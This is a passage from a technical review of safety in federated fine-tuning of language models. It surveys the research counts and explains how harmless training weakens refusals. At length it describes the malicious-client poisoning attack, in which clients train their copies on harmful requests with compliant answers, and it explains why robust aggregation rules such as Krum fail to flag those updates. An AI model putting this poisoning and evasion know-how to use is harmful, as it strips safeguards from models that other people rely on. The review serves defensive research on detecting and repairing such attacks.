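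The low figure for privacy is surprising, given that privacy is the usual reason for federated learning. Most researchers seem to have assumed that keeping data local protects privacy and then worked on making the method practical, so a paper can cite privacy as its motivation without contributing anything new to it. If work on privacy is also scarce in FedLLM research, the gap in attention between safety and privacy is much smaller than the gap between safety and performance.

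Jiang, You and colleagues provide a count for FedLLM. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work up to the end of 2025 that matched "federated learning" and "large language model". The search returned 613 results. They then removed papers that offered only ideas without a concrete method or any validation, and papers that used a language model merely as an auxiliary tool. This left 104, which they sorted into six categories. They give the sizes of five:

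| Topic | Papers | Share of the 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 28 | 27% |
| Fine-tuning methods | 26 | 25% |
| System architecture | 21 | 20% |
| Data security and privacy | 18 | 17% |
| Toolkits and benchmarks | 5 | 5% |

The table has no separate row for safety. Jiang, You and colleagues describe five federated methods for alignment and fairness in their chapter on data security and privacy. FedRLHF and a method that accounts for people's dislike of losses both train models on human preferences, and PluralLLM deals with groups whose preferences conflict. FedPSF-LLM filters out prompts that lead to discriminatory answers, and PFFPO aims to treat different groups of patients alike.

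If all five are among the 104 papers, alignment and fairness make up about 5 per cent of the field. The chapter describes no study that scores a model's answers to harmful requests, so the share for safety in the strict sense could be close to zero. Efficiency has received far more attention than safety on either definition, since most of the 26 papers on fine-tuning methods are about reducing memory use, computation or communication, and some of the work on architecture has the same aim.

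The comparison with privacy is much closer. Jiang, You and colleagues' chapter introduces six references each on privacy, on security, and on alignment and fairness. One review's references are a crude measure, but they don't support the idea that alignment gets much less attention than privacy. The missing topic is refusal of harmful requests, which is only one part of alignment.

The count itself may also be unreliable. The 26 papers on fine-tuning and the 18 on data security and privacy match the numbers of new references in the chapters on those topics. Those references include the original papers on LoRA and on direct preference optimisation (a common method of preference tuning), neither of which is about federated learning. If Jiang, You and colleagues sized their categories by counting references, the shares reflect how they divided up their own review. The shares may still be roughly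 right for the field, but a difference of a few papers would mean little.

The search also misses relevant work. It stops at the end of 2025, so it excludes the 2026 papers in the timeline. A database of published work tends to omit preprints, and much of this research first appears as preprints. A search for "large language model" could also miss a paper like *FedDetox*, whose title refers to small language models.

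### What a fair count would need

A better count would include preprints and conference papers, and its search terms would include "foundation model", "small language model" and "instruction tuning" as well as "large language model". The search should not require the word "safety", because papers that test for harmful answers often use other terms.

Such a search could return thousands of papers. *Evolving Topics in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that earlier reviews relied on people to select and sort the literature, which limits how much they can cover. One of the reviews it lists covered 84 papers from five years. It instead uses software to find the topics in a large collection of articles and track how they change.

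Software that groups papers by their vocabulary would be unreliable at sorting papers on safety. It might put a paper on encrypted updates together with one on harmful answers because both use the word "secure". A sensible compromise is to use software for the first selection and then have people check what each remaining paper measures. Two people should classify the same sample independently, since their disagreements would show how much the result depends on personal judgement.

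Papers would also need more than one label. Mohammad and Bayazıt test both privacy and truthfulness, and a single label would leave one of these out. Al Mamun and colleagues' paper should probably count as partly federated. Refusals, honesty and fairness should have separate figures, because a single figure for "responsible AI" could be high even if nobody tested refusals.

The choice of date for each paper also matters. Tao and colleagues released the first version of their paper in January 2026 and published it in July 2026. Counting by publication date would make the research look later than it was, and would distort the picture of recent work most. Reporting the number of safety papers each year along with their share would also help, because the number could double while the share stayed the same if the rest of the field doubled too.

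Finally, the count needs to be compared with the same count for research on centralised training. Suppose that 5 per cent of FedLLM papers test whether a model is safe. If the figure for centralised training is also 5 per cent, federated researchers neglect safety no more than other language model researchers do. If it is 20 per cent, the gap is specific to federation.

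## What safety work in centralised training relies on and federation removes

Much of the safety work in centralised training depends on reading the training data, which a federated server can't do. This is a practical reason to expect safety to receive less attention in federated training. Other safety work needs only the trained model, which the server has.

| Step | What the developer must see or control | Can a federated server still do it? |
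|---|---|---|
| Curating and filtering data | Every training example | No, though each client can filter its own data |
| Safety and preference tuning | Examples of good answers, and the training itself | Yes, on the combined model or through the clients |
| Screening data sent to a fine-tuning service | The customer's examples | No, because it receives only updates |
| Adversarial testing | A model that testers can prompt freely | Yes, for the shared model |
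| Evaluation before release | The finished model and suitable test questions | Yes for general tests, less well for specialised ones |
| Monitoring after release | Users' requests and the model's answers | Only if it hosts the model |
| Tracing a fault to its data | The examples, and a record of where each came from | No, though it can sometimes identify a client |
| Withdrawing a model | Every copy in use | No, because clients have copies |

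### Steps that depend on reading the data

A centralised developer decides what the model learns from. It can delete abusive messages, add examples of refusing harmful requests and leave out sources that look unreliable. In a federation of hospitals, the training data are whatever each hospital has on file. A hospital can filter its own records, but filtering is harder when the participants are phones or similar devices. *FedDetox* points out that filters built on large language models, such as Llama Guard, are too big for these devices.

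Fine-tuning services are a closer comparison, because their data also come from outsiders. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes services in which a customer uploads examples and the provider, such as OpenAI, trains the model on them. The customer can't directly change the model's parameters or the training procedure, and the provider can read the examples, reject some, add its own and decide how long to train. In a federation, the clients control both the data and the local training. The server can look for suspicious patterns in each client's update, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

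Reading the data doesn't prevent every safety problem, though. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, note that OpenAI checks uploaded data for explicitly harmful examples. Harmless data can also make a model less safe, and such a check lets it through. A federated server is therefore not much worse off against that kind of damage than a provider that reads every example.

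The bigger loss is the ability to trace a fault. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each training example by how much it weakens a model's safety. They first record two directions of change in the model's parameters, one from training on harmful examples and one from training on preferences for safe answers. They then calculate how a single training step on one example would change those parameters. The example's score is how far that step points in the harmful direction minus how far it points in the safe one.

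A centralised developer could use these scores to find the riskiest examples in a dataset that looks entirely harmless, but a federated server can't calculate them because it doesn't have the examples. The server could send the two directions to the clients and ask them to score their own data, but it would have to trust the results.

The server can save the shared model after every round and test each version. Suppose version 40 of the hospitals' chatbot recommends dangerous doses and version 39 does not. The operator then knows which hospitals took part in the round that caused the change. If it has kept their separate updates, it can apply them one at a time to see which is responsible. But it can't trace the fault to a particular record. Expelling the hospital isn't enough either, because every later version builds on version 40, so the operator would have to go back to version 39 and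 repeat the later rounds.

### Steps that need only the model

The server's operator can ask the shared model any question, run AdvBench on it, and hire people to try to trick it into giving harmful answers.

Oh and Bui (2026) are more pessimistic in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*. They rated six federated and six centralised benchmarks, and acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement. By these ratings, four of the centralised benchmarks directly measure whether a model has lost its alignment, while only one of the federated ones, FedLLM-Bench, does so even in part. Oh and Bui argue that this gap is structural, because the centralised tests need a kind of access to the model that federated privacy rules out.

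This claim is too strong for the shared model, because the server already has that model and testing it reveals nothing new about any client's data. If a federated benchmark has no test of refusals, its designers chose to leave one out. The argument works better for personalised models, Oh and Bui's main subject, because each client keeps training its own version and the server never sees that version's answers. One hospital's chatbot could stop refusing harmful requests while the shared model passes every test.

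Specialised tests are harder for the server to run, even on the shared model. Oh and Bui point out that the server often has no test data from the clients' fields. For example, a software company that runs the server may not know which questions to a hospital pharmacist's chatbot are dangerous. The hospitals know this, and they can write the tests, or run them locally and send back only the scores.

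Safety tuning carries over well to federated training because the server can do it without client data. Ye and colleagues propose that the server train the combined model for a few more steps on a mixture of ordinary examples and refusals. These examples can come from a public dataset, another language model, or the combined model itself.

Clients can also do the tuning. OpenFedLLM split 161,000 examples of human preferences among five simulated clients, two of which took part in each round. The resulting model was more harmless and more helpful than the starting model. FedAvg also scored better on all five measures than training on one client's data alone. The preferences came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset built for this purpose, and a real hospital is unlikely to have anything like it.

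### After release

Monitoring depends mainly on where the model runs. If the hospitals send their patients' questions to the server, the operator can log the answers and check them for problems. If each hospital runs the chatbot on its own computers, which is likely when the aim is to keep records in-house, the operator learns only what the hospitals report.

Overall figures can also hide a local problem, as Oh and Bui warn. Suppose 20 hospitals receive equal numbers of harmful requests, and the chatbot complies with 60 per cent of them at one hospital and 2 per cent at each of the others. The overall rate is 4.9 per cent, which looks like a small problem everywhere instead of a serious one at one hospital.

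A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it by switching it off. In federated training, the server sends copies of the model to the clients throughout. Its operator can stop sending new versions and ask the clients to delete the old ones, but can't ensure that they do. This loss of control comes from handing out copies, so centralised developers who publish a model's parameters have the same problem.

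### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In both centralised and federated training, a model that refuses harmful requests can become more willing to answer them after training on recipes, homework or computer code, so filtering out harmful text would not solve the problem.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought this to wide attention. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction data, including Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. After a single pass through the data, both models gave more harmful answers than before. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Qi and colleagues suggested that the original safety training might have covered these topics less well.

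Later experiments on newer models give a more detailed picture. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on Alpaca, varying the number of examples and comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA. Zhang and colleagues trained models on school mathematics and on database queries for up to 20 passes. Both groups then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions:

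| Study | Model | Harmless training | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Chen and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 general examples, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 general examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 general examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 general examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |
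| Zhang and colleagues | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics, 20 passes | 1.5% | 14.5% |
| | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Database queries, 20 passes | 1.5% | 45.0% |

The two studies used different judges, which may be why the same Llama model starts at 6.2 per cent in one and 1.5 per cent in the other. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

The LoRA results matter most here, because most federations use LoRA. LoRA seemed to protect Llama when there were only 100 training examples, but much of that protection was gone by 5,000. With the batch size that Guo, Chen and colleagues used, 100 examples take about 20 training steps and 5,000 take nearly 800. OpenFedLLM's general-purpose experiment had 200 rounds of ten steps, or 2,000 steps in sequence. The comparison is rough because batch sizes and learning rates differ between experiments, but a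 federation is likely to be closer to the 5,000-example case than to the 100-example one.

As with harmful data, tests of general ability may not reveal the damage. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68.6 to 65.3 per cent, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose.

Training on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on harmless data raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82 to 95 per cent. When 5 per cent of the training data was harmful questions with harmful answers, 94 to 96 per cent of harmful requests succeeded. Harmless data are less likely to weaken safety than harmful data, and the effect varies with the model, the subject and the length of training.

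How much safety a model loses in fine-tuning also varies by chance. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA to train two models on two harmless datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training). They then tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Both models became substantially more harmful after training on either dataset. But after four passes through one dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. A single run can therefore make one training method look safer than another when the difference is due to chance.

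Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage than training on the original answers. The damage therefore seems to come more from new content or a new style of answer than from the training process itself. This is a difficulty for federated learning, because the main reason to train on hospitals' private text is that it contains things the model has not seen.

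The damage is often easy to repair. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on harmless data still detected harmful requests internally, but its last layers no longer turned this into a refusal. After the 100-example run, training on ten safety examples brought compliance on HEx-PHI down to zero, and after the 5,000-example run, 50 such examples were enough. A federated server could make the same repair, because it needs only the combined model and a few safety examples of its own.

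The repair has to come after the last round, since further training on clients' data could undo it. A client that later personalises its copy could also undo it. Guo, Chen and colleagues used only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are typical of FedLLM research, and they leave open whether the largest models behave the same way.

### Whether averaging dilutes or spreads the damage

In principle, averaging can do both. Let $\Delta_k$ be the change that client $k$ makes to the model in one round, and let $v$ be a direction of change that weakens refusals. If the server averages the changes with weights $p_k$, the shared model moves in that direction by

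$$\Delta \cdot v = \sum_k p_k\,(\Delta_k \cdot v).$$

Averaging removes only the part of the damage on which the clients differ. Suppose four hospitals train models that count equally in the average. If training at one hospital moves its model four units in the harmful direction and the other three models don't move that way, the shared model moves one unit. The damage is a quarter of what it was at the first hospital, but all four hospitals now have it. If all four models move four units in that direction, so does the shared model.

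Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that harmless datasets may push models in similar directions. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its parameters moved steadily in the direction that harmful training would move them, and hardly at all in the safe direction. They report the same pattern with other models and data. If clients' models all drift this way, averaging them won't help much.

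In the same run, most of the safety loss came after most of the movement. A reward model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 early on, then dropped below 1 after the movement slowed. Oh and Bui describe a similar risk in federations, where each round starts from the slightly weakened model that the previous round produced. A loss of half a point per round would be hard to distinguish from chance, but it would add up to 50 points over 100 rounds. The server should therefore compare each version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

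With LoRA, the formula is only approximate. Servers usually average the two thin matrices separately, and multiplying those averages generally gives a different result from averaging the clients' products. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client sends 1 and 1, which multiply to 1, and another sends 3 and 3, which multiply to 9. The average of the products is 5, but the server's averages are 2 and 2, which multiply to 4. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the mismatch makes a real model more or less safe.

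Some evidence for dilution comes from centralised training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that blending a fine-tuned model with its original version can restore safety without extra safety data. But one of the two models in that blend has had no further training, whereas every model in a federated average has. It may be better to apply this result by having the server blend the averaged model with the original. With LoRA, a half-and-half blend is the frozen model plus half of the learned change, though it may lose some of what the clients taught the model.

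No published experiment appears to have settled the question using only harmless client data. Two studies come close, because they include federations without harmful data as a baseline. In one, Tao and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B, and MD-Judge rated 75.8 per cent of its answers to AdvBench safe when the clients held LMSYS-Chat, but only 53.9 per cent when they held WildChat. Repeating the two runs changed the scores by about a point at most, so the 22-point gap is probably not due to chance. It shows that the choice of ordinary conversations matters a great deal, but without a score from before training it can't establish a loss of safety, and it doesn't show an effect of averaging.

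Noh and Baek also measure the harm from unsafe text by comparing with a federation trained without it, so the baseline already includes any damage from harmless training.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a model that reliably refuses harmful requests and training it on the same harmless data in three ways: centrally on all the data, in a federation, and separately at each client. They would measure how reliably each model refuses harmful requests before and after training, and repeat each run with several random seeds. If refusals fell less in the federated model than in the central one, averaging would have diluted the damage. If they fell more than in some of the clients' own models, averaging would have spread damage to clients that would have avoided it by training alone.

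### Who answers for the shared model

When one company collects the data, trains the model and releases it, a person harmed by the model knows whom to blame. Zhang and colleagues note that providers of fine-tuning services face legal liability for safety failures even though customers supply the data. That makes some sense, because the provider controls the training and could have tested the model.

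Responsibility is harder to assign in a federation. Suppose the hospitals' chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The company that pre-trained the model can show that the model gave safe answers when the company released it. The server's operator can say it never saw the data, and each hospital can show that its own records contain nothing harmful. All of them may be telling the truth, because training on harmless data can make a model less safe.

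For this reason, a federation needs to divide the safety work before training starts. Laws such as the EU AI Act place duties on providers and users of AI systems, but the members still have to decide who carries out each task. The server's operator is the obvious choice for testing and repairing the shared model, since it has every version and needs no client data for either job. It should also keep those versions, with a list of the clients that took part in each round. The hospitals are better placed to write medical tests and report bad answers, because they know the field and see the patients. Any hospital that trains its copy further should have to test it again.

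The members also have to agree on a minimum safety score for releasing the model and on who can order everyone to stop using it. A hospital that has contributed years of records may not want to give a software company that power. But if each hospital decides for itself, one can keep using a chatbot that the others have already withdrawn as dangerous.

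## Malicious clients: training the shared model to comply with harmful requests

Rules for testing and withdrawing a chatbot help only if the members follow them. Ye and colleagues studied what happens when some members want the shared model to do harm, and presented their attack at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. A malicious client follows the protocol exactly but trains its copy of the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply with them, and FedAvg mixes the result into everyone's model.

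The attacker wants a chatbot that behaves normally with ordinary users but complies with dangerous requests. Suitable data are easy to get. In one version of the attack, Ye and colleagues used BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe to help developers make models safer. In the other, they generated the harmful data with a language model.

### Safety falls while helpfulness holds steady

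In Ye and colleagues' main experiments, seven of the ten clients had training data from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat conversations, and the other three had harmful data. In each of the 100 training rounds, the server sampled three clients, which trained for ten steps.

They compared FedAvg with six robust aggregation rules, all of which look only at the updates. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately and limit the influence of extreme values. Krum and DnC try to discard whole updates that look out of place. FoolsGold and Residual give suspicious clients less weight. The last three rows of the table are repairs that the server makes after training. These are the results with BeaverTails as the harmful data:

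| Training | Judge score, LMSYS-Chat | MT-Bench, LMSYS-Chat | Judge score, WildChat | MT-Bench, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 4.19 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| FedAvg, attacked | 25.96 | 4.14 | 12.31 | 4.54 |
| Median | 23.85 | 3.88 | 10.58 | 4.74 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 4.20 | 14.04 | 4.43 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 4.16 | 9.42 | 4.55 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 4.00 | 7.12 | 4.41 |
| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 3.95 | 10.96 | 4.55 |
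| Residual | 23.65 | 4.04 | 10.77 | 4.54 |
| Repair, level 1 | 44.23 | 4.11 | 17.50 | 4.85 |
| Repair, level 2 | 84.23 | 4.23 | 82.12 | 4.33 |
| Repair, level 3 | 72.88 | 3.73 | 57.69 | 4.39 |

With LMSYS-Chat, the attack cut the judge score by 40 points and the helpfulness score by 0.05. Harmful data written by a language model did more damage, lowering the judge score to 11.35 with LMSYS-Chat and 5.78 with WildChat.

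Krum scored best of the six rules on LMSYS-Chat, with 27.88. Its lead over plain averaging was only ten more safe answers to AdvBench's 520 requests, which could easily be chance. On WildChat, five of the six rules did worse than plain averaging.

Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that existing defences improve safety by at most 4 per cent, but their tables contain larger gains. Against the machine-written data, Krum added 5.4 points to the judge score with LMSYS-Chat, and DnC added 15 points to the rule score with WildChat. DnC still reached only 45.58, compared with 79.04 without an attack.

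### Why the harmful updates don't stand out

Ye and colleagues explain the failure by comparing their attack with an older one on image classifiers. A malicious client that labels pictures of cats as dogs contradicts what the honest clients teach, so its update pulls the model the other way. With chatbots, the two kinds of training conflict much less. An honest client teaches the model to answer a question about sandwiches directly and in detail, and a malicious client teaches it to answer a question about bombs in the same way, so much of the change to the weights is the same.

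A simplified example shows how this can defeat a rule based on distance. Suppose the part of an update that teaches detailed answers has length 10, and the part that weakens refusals has length 2 and lies at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between an honest update and a malicious one, which is 1 when two updates point in exactly the same direction, is then

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{10 \times \sqrt{10^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.98.$$

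The two updates are 2 units apart. If another honest client's update differs by 3 units because its users talk about tax law, that client looks more suspicious than the attacker.

Ye and colleagues tested their explanation by giving each of five datasets (three harmless and two harmful) to two clients and comparing the clients' updates in round 100. The updates from honest and malicious clients did not form separate groups, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

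That is good evidence that the malicious updates are not outliers, but they may still be distinguishable from benign ones. The two must differ somewhere, or the attack wouldn't work, and Tao and colleagues later trained a detector to find the difference.

### Three updates are too few for Krum

There is a simpler reason for the robust rules to fail in the main experiment, which is that the server drew so few clients. Three clients out of ten make 120 possible draws. With three malicious clients in the federation, the draws divide up like this:

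| Malicious clients drawn | Number of draws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 29.2% |
| 1 | 63 | 52.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8% |

About 71 per cent of rounds include a malicious client, and about 18 per cent have a malicious majority. In the latter, attackers supply most of the updates being averaged, so an aggregation rule that favours the majority will favour their updates.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. Robust averaging may fail to converge when the server draws few clients, because some rounds are then likely to have a majority of Byzantine clients, the field's term for participants that may behave in any way. The paper derives how many clients the server should draw to keep the number of Byzantine ones below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

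In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that plain averaging cannot withstand even one client that sends whatever it likes. Suppose two honest clients send 0.2 and 0.4 for some parameter, and an attacker who knows this wants the average to be 1. The attacker sends 2.4, because (0.2 + 0.4 + 2.4) / 3 = 1. Blanchard and colleagues then designed Krum, which checks for values that are far from the others, as 2.4 is here. Krum requires more than a simple majority of clients to be honest.

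With $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server finds the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to each update $V_i$ and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2.$$

It then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. Blanchard and colleagues prove that training converges under this rule if

$$2f + 2 < n$$

and some further conditions hold. With three updates, the inequality becomes $2f < 1$, so it allows no malicious clients at all. If the server assumed that one of the three was malicious, it would have to add up $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$ distances, and every update would score zero. Tolerating one malicious client takes at least five updates, and tolerating three takes at least nine.

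If the server had used all ten clients in every round, it would have had enough updates. But the proof also assumes that the honest updates are random draws around one common direction $g$, and that they stay close to it:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert.$$

Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and $g$, and $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $f$. For ten clients, three of them malicious, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives $\eta \approx 9.1$, so honest updates could typically differ from $g$ by no more than about 11 per cent of its length. Updates from clients whose users talk about different things are unlikely to be that close.

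The theorem also guarantees only that training will progress in the honest direction on average. It doesn't rule out Krum accepting an update that also weakens refusals.

So the guarantee did not apply to Ye and colleagues' main experiment, and Krum's result there is weak evidence of how it would perform with more updates per round. The guarantee did not apply to their comparison of five datasets either, because four of the ten clients were malicious and the guarantee requires at least eleven updates to tolerate four.

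Ye and colleagues also ran the attack with 50 and 100 clients, keeping the malicious share at 30 per cent. The judge scores were:

| Training | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 55.96 | 54.62 |
| FedAvg, attacked | 11.35 | 9.42 |
| Krum | 10.77 | 14.04 |
| DnC | 12.88 | 15.19 |
| Repair, level 2 | 80.77 | 82.12 |

The attack doesn't depend on having only ten clients. But Ye and colleagues don't state how many clients the server drew per round in these runs. If it still drew three, Krum had the same problem as before. Drawing ten would have helped, but by simple counting, about 35 per cent of rounds would still have included four or more malicious clients, too many for Krum's guarantee.

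### Honest clients that differ give attackers cover

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, removed the sampling problem. They used all 15 of their clients in every round, and in their test of robust rules only three were malicious, so the honest clients always had a large majority. The 12 honest clients held medical exam questions, mathematics problems, or six of each. The model was Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, which Microsoft had already trained to refuse, and it gave harmful answers to 1.3 per cent of AdvBench requests before the attack. Afterwards the share of harmful answers, where lower is better, was:

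| Rule | All medical | All mathematics | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering, which groups similar updates and limits their size, stopped the attack almost completely when the honest clients all had the same kind of data. DnC did so when that data was medical but failed badly when it was mathematical. No rule worked when the honest clients were split between the two subjects.

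So having too few updates can't be the whole explanation. Filtering out unusual updates works only if the honest ones resemble each other, but clients usually federate because each has data the others lack. Exam questions also make the attack easier to detect, because they look very little like harmful requests. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the honest clients held general conversations, which are closer in form to the attackers' data. That may be why DnC did so much worse there, although the experiments also differ in their models and number of clients.

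### How many attackers it takes

Three malicious hospitals out of ten would be a remarkable conspiracy. It's easier to imagine in an open federation of phones, where one person might register many devices. Ye and colleagues therefore also varied the share, with WildChat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the harmful data. They report only the rule score for these runs, which was 79.04 without an attack:

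| Malicious clients out of ten | FedAvg | Krum | DnC | Repair, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.81 | 47.69 | 47.88 | 75.77 |
| 2 | 36.15 | 53.08 | 56.73 | 74.23 |
| 3 | 38.65 | 40.00 | 41.15 | 82.12 |
| 4 | 34.04 | 36.92 | 34.23 | 77.69 |

A single attacker took 24 points off the score, although it could never be a majority of the three clients drawn each round and would be absent from about 70 per cent of rounds. Krum and DnC both did about 7 points worse than plain averaging against one attacker and at least 17 points better against two. Such swings suggest that chance plays a large part in these scores, so small differences between rules don't mean much.

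In 2026, Tao and colleagues repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also used ten clients and drew three per round, so the same sampling arithmetic applies. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, they got these judge scores:

| Malicious share | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Rounds with an attacker | Rounds with a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.77 | 96.15 | 0% | 0% |
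| 20% | 20.77 | 66.92 | 53% | 7% |
| 30% | 14.81 | 44.23 | 71% | 18% |
| 40% | 7.31 | 39.81 | 83% | 33% |
| 50% | 7.69 | 24.42 | 92% | 50% |

With two malicious clients, Llama's safety had already fallen by 55 points, although attackers were expected to form a majority in only 7 per cent of rounds. Most of the damage probably came from rounds in which a single malicious client supplied a third of the average. Additional malicious clients could reduce Llama's safety only a little further. Qwen started out safer and declined more gradually.

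The models also differed in how much robust aggregation helped. Tao and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of choosing one. When 30 per cent of clients were malicious, it raised Qwen's judge score from 44.23 to 59.04. Across all four combinations of honest and harmful data, it recovered between 29 and 45 per cent of what Qwen had lost to the attack. Llama's score rose by less than 6 points with LMSYS-Chat and fell slightly with WildChat. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences fail therefore fits the Llama models better than Qwen. Even with Multi-Krum, though, Qwen was much less safe than it would have been without an attack.

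### Models that already refuse

Ye and colleagues' attack mostly stopped the pre-trained Llama2-7B from learning to refuse, rather than removing existing safety alignment. The same attack cut Mistral-7B's rule score from 89.81 to 45.77, so the result isn't limited to one model. But a real federation would probably start from a model whose developer had already taught it to refuse.

Starting with a model that refuses most harmful requests doesn't seem to protect it from malicious clients. Li and colleagues used four models, from Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, each of which initially gave harmful answers to less than 4 per cent of requests. They then trained the models with one or five malicious clients out of 15. With LoRA, the share of harmful answers exceeded 70 per cent by round 20 in most cases. The share rose on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two sets of harmful requests, so the effect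 is less likely to come from the wording of one benchmark.

Two methods that train even fewer parameters than LoRA were somewhat less vulnerable, with typically 40 to 60 per cent of answers being harmful. They also taught the models medicine less reliably, because a method that changes the model less limits honest clients as well as attackers.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Ye and colleagues' scores. Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, twenty times Ye and colleagues' starting rate, and had each client train for 50 steps per round instead of ten. They also used an OpenAI model as the judge. Training with such a high learning rate and so many steps can quickly overwrite a model's existing behavior, so a federation that used lower settings might lose its safety more slowly.

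### Repairing the model after training

Robust aggregation doesn't reliably keep harmful updates out, so Ye and colleagues have the server repair the finished model with safety tuning. They used 1,000 examples and trained for 500 steps, half as many as the 1,000 sequential steps of federated training (100 rounds of ten steps each).

The three levels of repair differ in where the examples come from. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the judge score was 25.96 before repair. It rose to 44.23 with examples from an existing dataset (level 1), to 84.23 with examples that another language model wrote (level 2), and to 72.88 with examples that the attacked model wrote itself (level 3).

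Level 3 works even though the model that writes the refusals has itself stopped refusing harmful requests. When the model writes them, the server reminds it that each harmful request is dangerous and asks for a safe response. The attacked model can evidently still produce one when reminded, and the tuning teaches it to do so without the reminder. Level 3 reduced helpfulness somewhat on LMSYS-Chat, where the MT-Bench score fell from 4.14 to 3.73. Level 2 did not reduce helpfulness there, though it lowered the WildChat score from 4.54 to 4.33.

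Levels 2 and 3 did more than undo the attack, since both produced safer models than the federation without attackers, which had scored 66.15. When Ye and colleagues applied level 2 to a WildChat federation with no malicious clients, the judge score rose from 43.27 to 74.62. Training on honest clients' conversations evidently hadn't made the model refuse very consistently, so a federation could benefit from this tuning even if it trusted all its members.

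Level 1 was much weaker. It recovered about 45 per cent of the loss with LMSYS-Chat and only 17 per cent with WildChat, although it used the same number of examples and steps. The choice of examples matters, so an operator can't assume that every public safety dataset will work.

Li and colleagues are less enthusiastic about repair. In their test, the attackers took part only in the early rounds, and further training by honest clients on medical questions left most of the damage in place. A few rounds of safety training at the end then brought harmful answers below 10 per cent, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3 per cent of its accuracy on the medical questions and 20 per cent on mathematics. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the repair "significantly sacrifices" accuracy on the target task. That seems too strong for this model, because its accuracy on the target task, medicine,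 fell by at most 3 per cent. Ye and colleagues may have seen smaller losses because they mixed ordinary examples with refusals, whereas Li and colleagues drew their repair data from a dataset built for harmlessness.

Neither study tested whether the repaired model refuses too much. Ye and colleagues measured safety only on AdvBench, which can't reveal excessive refusals. MT-Bench's general questions might not reveal them either. A hospital would have to check separately that the repaired chatbot still tells a pharmacist what dose of a drug is lethal.

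## Detecting harmful updates without seeing the data

Keeping harmful updates out of the average would be better than repairing the model afterwards, but the server would have to recognise them. Ye and colleagues concluded that it probably can't, because they found no pattern separating malicious updates from honest ones. In 2026, Tao and colleagues repeated the attack and reported that a simple classifier separates the two almost perfectly.

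### Why both findings can be true

Ye and colleagues looked for groups among the clients' updates using pairwise cosine similarity. This method treats all parameters alike and uses no information about which clients are malicious. Tao and colleagues instead trained a classifier on updates they had labelled as benign or malicious, so it could learn which parameters help tell the two apart.

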